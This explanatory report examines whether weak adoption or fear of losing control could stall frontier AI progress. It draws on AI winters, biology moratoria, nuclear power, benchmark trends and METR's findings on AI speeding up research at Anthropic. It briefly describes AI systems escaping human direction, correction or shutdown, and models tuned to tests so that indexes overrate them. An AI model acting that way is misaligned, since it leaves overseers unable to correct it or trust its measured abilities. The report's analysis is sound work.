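# Could slow adoption or fear of losing control stall the development of advanced AI?

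## What would it mean for AI development to stall?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. They write text and software, solve mathematical problems and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without help. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The models have improved quickly for several years. Some observers think this progress will end for reasons that have little to do with science. Their claim takes two forms.

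In one scenario, demand for AI is too weak to fund further development. Developers commit money to staff and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) long before a model earns anything. They fund the next round of spending with revenue from users and money from investors who hope that revenue will grow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this loop as a flywheel, in which more revenue means more money for computing power. If households and firms adopt AI too slowly, or pay too little for it, revenue and investment fall and developers don't train the next model. At worst, the result is an "AI winter", the field's name for a period of collapsed funding and interest after disappointed expectations.

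Development could also stall despite available funding if people fear losing control of AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Developers may then hold back voluntarily, under public pressure or because a government orders them to. This fear and slow adoption can also act together, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and so impede adoption.

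### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a new model begins with research. Some staff test ideas in small experiments and keep the ones that seem likely to work at full scale, while others collect and clean the training data. Pretraining, the compute-heavy first stage of training, comes next. In this stage the model learns from a very large body of text, images and other material. Bengio and colleagues write that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

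Developers then refine the result, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, but nobody has such a checker for choosing a promising research direction, so RL is harder to apply there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this contrast from MIT Technology Review. A model can therefore improve quickly at one kind of work and slowly at another.

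A company alternates between training and testing a model until it meets its specification. The company may then use the model internally before releasing it through an app, an interface for other companies' software, or a public download. It continues to update the model after release.

A shortage of money would presumably affect pretraining most, because it requires enormous spending on chips. Fear of losing control can affect more stages, since it can lead a developer to stop a training run, restrict internal use or postpone a release. A developer that only postpones the release still has the stronger model.

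Compute, algorithms and researchers determine how fast AI develops, and money buys all three. Because gains from the first two multiply, forecasters use the term "effective compute", which means the computing power used in training times the gain from better algorithms. A developer that doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute.

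AI is now an input to its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the current gain to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, AI would still help a developer make progress after it stopped adding chips, although the AI needs chips to run too.

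This evidence comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It also attributes the gain mostly to AI assisting people. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, would go much further.

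### Four different outcomes

A **stall in capabilities** is a period of a year or more in which the best models hardly improve on tests. For example, capabilities would have stalled if the strongest models of December 2027, both released and unreleased, could do no more than those of December 2026.

With a **slower pace**, capabilities keep rising, but by less each year. AI models that answer without first working through intermediate steps are a small example. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, these models have gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The frontier as a whole, led by "reasoning" models that do take those steps, has gained 14 points a year. A slower pace can be deliberate. Advocates of "pacing" want capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whereas a pause stops some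 defined activity for a time, as happened more than once in 2026.

A **delayed release** leaves the public with an older model while a stronger one exists. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it had released none of them when METR published in November. The company may have been holding them back or may simply not have launched them yet, but either way they are evidence about the rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

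The fourth outcome is **slow use of what already exists**. By 2026, AI agents, which are systems that use software tools on their own, had scored between 66% and 93% on four tests of practical computer work. Yet in most business functions, fewer than 10% of organisations had deployed them, according to Stanford University figures reproduced by Globaia, a group that charts global trends. Economists distinguish adoption, when a person or firm starts using AI, from diffusion, the longer process in which a technology spreads and people reorganise work around it. A developer's income depends on both the breadth of adoption (the share of firms or people that use AI) and its intensity (how much each of them uses or spends).

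*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, because people who confuse them can disagree by decades while looking at the same facts. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording explains part of that 69-year gap, since it can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, many respondents evidently saw no contradiction between very capable machines and slow use of them. Slow use becomes a stall only if it also cuts off funding, and that claim needs its own evidence.

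### Measuring the pace

Single tests wear out: once the best models score near 100%, nobody can tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests. For each one, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's general capability, *D* the difficulty of the test and *a* the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from every result it has. An easy test and a hard one can then share a scale as long as some models have taken both, and an old model and a new one become comparable without ever having sat the same test.

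Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In Globaia's rendering of the data, the top score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. Extending the later rate of 14 points a year from the scores of the first reasoning models gives about 167 to 170 for November 2026, slightly below the actual record.

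One flat quarter on the index would be weak evidence of a stall. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate. Scores also shift when Epoch refits its statistical model to new data. Developers can tune their models to the tests, and Epoch concedes that the index will then overrate some of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

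METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has more intuitive units. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself runs.

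The original paper found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Globaia puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days and the frontier time horizon in April 2026 at about 17 hours. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls any value above 16 hours on its test suite unreliable. The suite had 228 tasks after METR enlarged it in January 2026, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

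METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

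ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more for detecting a stall than the level of the horizons. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

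More seriously, the horizon may not describe ordinary work at all. METR (2026) itself warned in January that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real tasks are messier and the horizons on them far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. But people tend to give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the success rate measured in usage data. Still, a slowdown in useful work could occur while test scores rise, and neither of the two measures would show it quickly.

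### From plateau to acceleration

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau before 2030, for example because data or energy run short. They thought it could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They included four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. They considered current trends consistent with continued improvement but declined to predict whether the pace would hold.

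On the ECI, a plateau would leave the record near 174. Growth of 14 points a year would instead add a little over 40 points by the start of 2030, compared with the 52-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The two examples of what might cause a plateau are physical or technical, and don't include weak demand or fear of losing control. In later work relevant to one of these examples, METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data, algorithms or compute would block progress over the following 12 months, although its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

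Opinions differ on how fast AI will advance and whether to slow it down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to spread slowly, and Naam thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts. The six authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz also expects acceleration and would like the laboratories to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and President Donald Trump disagree with him.

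## Have disappointment or fear stalled technologies before?

Funding for AI research has fallen sharply at least twice after disappointed expectations, in the mid-1970s and again from about 1987. Fear has also slowed technologies, mostly outside computing. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and for more than thirty years American utilities started no reactors that they later completed. In most of these cases, other factors were present at the same time, such as rising costs or the arrival of a cheaper product, so timing alone is not enough to identify the cause.

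### The AI winters

The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 conference panel, where researchers who had lived through the funding cuts of the 1970s warned that people in the field were overselling AI again. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research ended.

Governments paid for most early AI research. The United States lost patience with machine translation first. Its agencies had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a committee of seven scientists reported that human translators were still faster, cheaper and more accurate. The government then cut the programme drastically.

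Britain followed in 1973. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for an outside view of AI. Lighthill describes his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of industrial automation and computer models of the nervous system, but he objected to the work meant to connect the two, chiefly on robots, because it had produced far less than researchers had promised. One technical reason was "combinatorial explosion". A program that weighs ten options at each step faces 100 possibilities after two steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones.

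The council published the survey with comments from four researchers in what people now call the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited none of their papers. The government still relied on the report when it ended support for AI at most universities, though Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex kept their groups.

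American funding had already tightened for another reason. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. DARPA, the department's research agency and the main sponsor of American AI, was therefore looking for usable products before Lighthill wrote his report. It spent about $3 million a year on programs that understood speech, and in 1976 it declined to fund a successor. One of the programs had met the formal target, but it recognised its vocabulary of about 1,000 words only when speakers kept to rigid sentence patterns.

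Companies paid for much of the next boom, in expert systems. These programs apply rules that programmers write down after interviewing a specialist, and vendors promised the specialist's judgement at a fraction of the price. One system checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms set up AI departments and bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988.

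The market for Lisp machines collapsed after ordinary workstations began, in 1987, to run Lisp well enough for much less money. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt that year, and an industry worth perhaps half a billion dollars soon largely disappeared. Expert systems also disappointed buyers. They failed on cases their rules didn't cover, new rules interfered with old ones, and maintenance cost more than many buyers had expected. But cheaper hardware would probably have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if every customer had been happy with the software.

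Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge, converse and translate. The ministry spent roughly ¥57 billion, or more than $300 million, over about a decade. Its engineers built working parallel computers, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special ones lost their advantage, and the project failed commercially. Research continued on concurrent logic programming, a way of running many logical deductions at once.

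The project had a larger effect abroad. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Department spent $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, although DARPA turned away from AI in the later years. Britain announced a £350 million programme in 1983, including industry's share. Fearing a foreign rival, governments thus resumed the funding they had cut out of disappointment ten years earlier.

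It is hard to say how far total funding fell in either AI winter, because most surviving figures describe a single contract, programme or market. It is also doubtful that capabilities stalled. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, and two years later a system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. This work was cheap enough to survive on small grants. Training a frontier model costs too much for that, so a collapse in funding could do more damage today.

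The AI winters are an imperfect precedent for another reason. Funders and customers left because AI could not do what its promoters had promised, whereas the worry about slow adoption is that people will not pay enough for AI even if it works as promised.

### Moratoria in biology

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but they worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses. The appeal almost certainly caused the delay, because laboratories were able to do the experiments and held off.

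The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, though they kept a ban on the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made these principles conditions of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years as the feared accidents did not occur. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978.

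Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA with keeping research from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, but doubts that AI companies could repeat it. It argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. One company's failure doesn't establish a rule, but the timing of Asilomar fits the argument, since Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, wasn't founded until 1976.

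The pause on "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study it, was narrower. Two teams caused an outcry in 2011 when they altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The pause affected around 20 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. In December 2017, a review process for individual proposals replaced the pause. Fear clearly caused the pause, which came within months of the accidents, but it bound only people who wanted federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

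European governments went further with genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Union approved no new ones between late 1998 and May 2004. No law forbade approval, but a group of member states declared in 1999 that they would block applications until there were stricter rules on labelling and traceability. The disease BSE had recently discredited official assurances about food, and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products. The crops had not visibly harmed anyone who ate them. Farmers could go on planting conventional seed, and shoppers saw little benefit in the new varieties, so Europeans gave up little by refusing them.

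The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2006. The halt had formally ended by then, but European farmers have grown hardly any GM crops since. GM crops still spread elsewhere, and the area planted with them worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004.

Human reproductive cloning looks like the most complete case of fear stopping a technology, but it is weak evidence about whether fear can stop one that people have strong incentives to develop. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries passed bans. More than a quarter of a century after Dolly, there is still no verified birth of a cloned human. But cloning is also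 dangerous, and there is little demand for it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die early or have defects. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other treatments.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities wanted reactors, at least in the 1960s, but the early prices were misleading. General Electric and Westinghouse sold finished plants at fixed prices far below cost, hoping that construction would become cheaper with practice. According to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, they lost more than $1 billion.

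Nuclear plants became more expensive to build. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission already saw costs rising in March 1968, and that some of the increase affected coal plants as well. The Cato Institute found that construction costs rose by 190% across the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and completed before the Three Mile Island accident.

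On 28 March 1979, a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted and released a small amount of radioactive gas, injuring no one. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, reject the common view that American nuclear power began to decline with this accident. They find that utilities had made about 40% of all their reactor cancellations before 1979, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

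Demand for electricity had fallen short of the industry's expectations. It grew by about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973, but by only about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Utilities aim to keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand; by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then approached 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes a decade to build. Koomey and Hultman also mention a 1978 law that opened power generation to competition, so that investors rather than customers bore the risk of overruns.

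Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reach the opposite conclusion. They construct a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries whose reactor programmes had developed like the American one before 1979. The real United States now has about 200 fewer reactors than the synthetic one. But that gap also includes the effects of anything else that hit the United States and not the other countries at about the same time, possibly including the new competition law. Some of their estimates are also hard to believe. They calculate that without the accident, reactors would be about three times as powerful and the grid nearly five times as large.

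They are more persuasive on plants that were already under construction. Utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors under construction in 1979 cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. His figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which uses "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply* (2016) that this leaves out interest, so a long delay costs more than such figures suggest.

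Fear could also have raised costs before 1979 through regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) try to separate the causes of rising costs in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first fit a standard learning curve, *C* ∝ *x*^(−*b*), where *C* is the cost per unit of capacity and *x* is the total capacity built so far. If *b* is positive, costs fall each time *x* doubles. For the United States, they find that each doubling instead multiplied costs by about 2.15.

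Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The Institute for Progress attributes much of this to regulation, because new rules required more engineers and managers. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious. They modelled one component in detail, the containment building that surrounds the reactor, and attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with construction. Redesign accounted for roughly another 30%, and poor productivity on site, where workers reported waiting for tools and materials, accounted for most of the rest. Some of the redesign was also for safety, so safety's total share was at least 30%, but the containment building made up only 3 to 4% of the plant's total cost in the earlier years.

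So the accident can't have stopped new orders, because costs and weak demand had nearly ended them by 1978. It probably did cause many half-built plants to be abandoned, though high interest rates would have stopped some of them anyway. Broader public fear contributed more than the accident did, since safety rules had been multiplying since the late 1960s, but how much more is unclear. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a research group that works on the future of AI, attributes most of the cost increase to regulation, while the containment study supports a smaller share.

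Germany is a cleaner test because it closed reactors it had already paid for, so construction costs can't explain the closures. Angela Merkel's government decided to close them after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the fleet added $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Italy had closed its four plants by 1990, following a referendum held after Chernobyl. France, by contrast, adopted its nuclear programme without a parliamentary debate and, despite large protests, still generates about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

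Subsidies did not easily reverse the decline of nuclear power in the United States. New subsidies in 2005 led companies to start building four reactors, according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute. The builders abandoned two of them and finished the other two in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, drew on such episodes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which made slowing AI a respectable subject among people who worry about its dangers. Many of them had thought the idea futile or extreme. Grace argues that restraint is ordinary, and lists valuable technologies that caution has slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, GM foods, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators, for example, allowed no human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s,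 while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace uses a simple game to answer the usual objection that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit building a powerful AI system. If only one builds, it takes the other's 10 units. But if either or both build, there is a probability *p* that this destroys everything and both players lose their 10 units.

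If the other player holds back, a player who builds expects 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*, and one who also holds back gets 0, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 45%. If the other player builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Grace works through the case where *p* is 50%, in which each player does best by copying the other. Two players who trust each other to hold back can then both do so without a treaty.

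She acknowledges that she made up these payoffs. She also reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the risk of human extinction at 5 to 10%, and at that risk everyone in this game builds. At a risk of 5%, extinction would have to be 17 times as bad as losing the race before holding back became the better response to others holding back. Most people would surely consider it worse than that, but a company that faces bankruptcy if it loses may not.

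Grace also argues that coordination does not require a world government. People follow norms because they share interests or fear disapproval, and quite different countries have adopted similar limits on human genetic modification. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, his own government imprisoned him. Critics reply that a delay might last only a year or two, or that computing power would accumulate in the meantime and make later progress more abrupt. Grace thinks even a two-year delay would be worthwhile, and concedes that the second argument could go either way.

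A more basic weakness is that she lists only technologies that people did slow down. Her list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that spread even though people feared them. It also mixes delays of a few years with outright bans.

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists GM crops, human genetic engineering and the AI winters, but only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not studied.

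Climate scientists and activists have prevented most experiments in geoengineering, which here means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit global warming. Opponents then cite the lack of experiments as proof that nobody knows whether the method is safe. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates geoengineering's potential benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times its cost. A challenge trial, in which volunteers are deliberately exposed to a virus, might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts points out that regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

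The group's own main doubt is that companies may not have had much temptation to resist, because a utility or an oil company can't collect most of what society would gain from cleaner air or a cooler planet. AI companies expect to keep more of the value they create. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor early in its construction, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. And the danger from reactors grows roughly with their number. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, holding back AI as effectively as nuclear power was held back would still be inadequate.

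### When a brake held

In these cases a small number of decision-makers could stop most of the work. One council controlled funding for British AI, and only a few dozen laboratories could do recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974. Users also had alternatives, since German households could get electricity from other sources after the 2011 nuclear phase-out decision and European farmers could plant conventional seed.

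Visible harm mattered less consistently. It helps explain the timing of events in Germany and of the gain-of-function pause, but the Asilomar scientists acted before any harm had occurred, because they understood the risk themselves. When politicians or the public had to act, an accident usually came first, though in the case of BSE a different product had caused the harm.

Halts lasted when a body enforced them, but only within that body's authority. European governments could keep GM crops out of Europe but not out of Argentina. The White House had little control beyond federal grants.

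Weak rivalry seems to be the most important condition for a worldwide halt. Countries that kept their nuclear reactors gained no decisive advantage over Germany, which closed its own. By contrast, Japan's computer project was enough to make Britain and the United States fund AI again. Nine cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, particularly as several usually occur together. The table applies the conditions to each case.

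| Case | Few suppliers or funders | Substitutes | Visible harm | Body able to enforce | Weak rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | Yes | Yes, other research | No | Yes, through grants | Until 1982 | Most universities lost support for about ten years |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | Yes | Yes, workstations | No | No | No | Market collapsed; Lisp software moved to other machines |
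| Fifth Generation, 1982 to early 1990s | Yes, one ministry | Yes, ordinary processors | No | Yes, through its budget | No | Commercial failure; some research continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly, safer experiments | No | Yes, through grants from 1976 | Partly | Seven-month halt, then safety rules |
| US reactors, 1970s onwards | Yes | Yes, coal and gas | Yes, from 1979 | Yes | Yes | Orders ended, largely because of cost and weak demand |
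| German reactors, 2011–23 | Yes | Yes, other power sources | Yes, in Japan | Yes | Yes | All closed |
| GM crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | Yes | Yes, conventional seed | No, but BSE had shaken trust | Within the EU | No | No new approvals; rapid growth elsewhere |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Yes | Partly | Laboratory accidents | Only over federal money | Partly | Three-year pause with many exemptions |
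| Human reproductive cloning, 1997 onwards | Yes | Yes, fertility treatment | In animals | In many countries | Yes | No verified birth, but little demand |

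## How could weak adoption slow the laboratories?

In 1973 one council controlled most of the money for British AI research. Frontier developers now get money from several sources, and customers are only one of them, so weak adoption would slow them indirectly. They could have less money for computing power, and they could learn less from people using their products. One problem can occur without the other. A developer with rich backers and few users, for example, can afford to train new models but finds out little about where its old ones fail.

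### From revenue to computing power

A developer that sells less than it expected also finds it harder to raise money, because investors take today's revenue as evidence of what later models will earn. With less money, it can buy fewer chips, so it must train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. Researchers can use some of the chips that would have served users if demand had been stronger, but someone still has to pay for them.

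Epoch AI expects investors to fund increases in computing power in steps of perhaps ten times, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. It points out that the second phase of Colossus, a data centre of xAI (now SpaceXAI), needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch expects investors to wait after each step for products to reach customers, then look at the returns and decide whether to go on. Weak adoption would slow the laboratories mainly when investors make these decisions.

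The steps also take longer as they get bigger. Epoch AI defines the lead time as the period between planning a new model and deploying it. Renting chips for less than $30 million adds almost nothing to it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre for $3 billion takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year, although in a caveat at the end of the same analysis it gives eight months and considers four plausible.

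In mid-2025, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion and growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If that trend continued, the equipment would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Assuming longer lead times, which accumulate from one step to the next, Epoch projects that it would reach a trillion around 2035, with average growth of only about 1.5 times a year.

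This forecast is for all the compute a company owns or rents, not for its largest training run. Developers can give training a larger share of their chips, so Epoch thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027. Lead times can also shrink. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a government could pay for a lot of construction up front. Epoch still expected a slowdown, even if demand didn't collapse.

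Weak demand would make the slowdown worse, but with a delay. A data centre may open two years after a company orders it, so computing power would keep growing for a while after adoption fell short of expectations. The recovery would also be slow, because a developer that cancelled its orders would have to join the queue again.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) attempts to model the whole loop from AI investment to economic output and back. In the model, society invests in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software, all of which add to effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of the economy's tasks, with more "digital workers" available for each. Output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI.

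The investor in GATE is a benevolent planner who tries to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time and, in the standard version, foresees the results perfectly. Epoch AI included the cost of expanding capital quickly and physical constraints such as energy. It left out the supply and quality of training data, and it assumed a fixed set of tasks that AI takes over by a simple rule. In this model, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about a fifth of what the world produces in a year. Epoch calls this prediction dubious. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how much computing power automation requires and update their beliefs as they see results. Epoch expects this to reduce investment.

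GATE is a poor guide to weak adoption because its planner doesn't have to persuade lenders or explain a bad year to shareholders. It is useful here for showing the optimists' view that if AI will eventually do most work, current spending is far too low and a patient investor should ignore a few years of poor sales. Real investors spend much less than $25 trillion partly because they doubt this, and adoption figures can increase or reduce that doubt.

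### Who pays when customers don't

Investors can keep a developer growing for some time without enough revenue if they expect it to earn more later. An investor who believes that a model two generations away will automate much of office work may not care how many companies use the present one. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the few inputs to AI forecasts with predictive value, because investors make informed bets with their own money. But funding based on expectations can stop while revenue is still rising, if revenue rises less than investors had assumed.

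Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and can use the profits to pay for new models. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable parent company, so a shortage of outside money would hurt them first. The shortage might change which company leads more than it changes how fast the most advanced models improve. If OpenAI and Anthropic cancelled orders for chips, Alphabet could probably buy chips more cheaply.

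But a parent company's willingness to keep funding a laboratory depends partly on its rivals. Alphabet has good reason to spend heavily while other companies threaten its search business. If those companies ran out of money, it would have less reason to hurry, and its shareholders might ask why it was still spending. Subsidies therefore make a complete stop unlikely, but they don't guarantee that development would continue at the same pace.

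### How much would less computing power slow progress?

The following example is only illustrative. Suppose that the compute a developer uses in training grows fivefold a year, while better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Capabilities tend to rise by similar amounts each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so it makes sense to measure progress in logarithms. If a shortage of money cuts the growth of compute from fivefold to twofold and algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows sixfold a year. Progress then runs at

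ln 6 / ln 15 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66% of its former pace. If compute doesn't grow at all, the figure is ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%.

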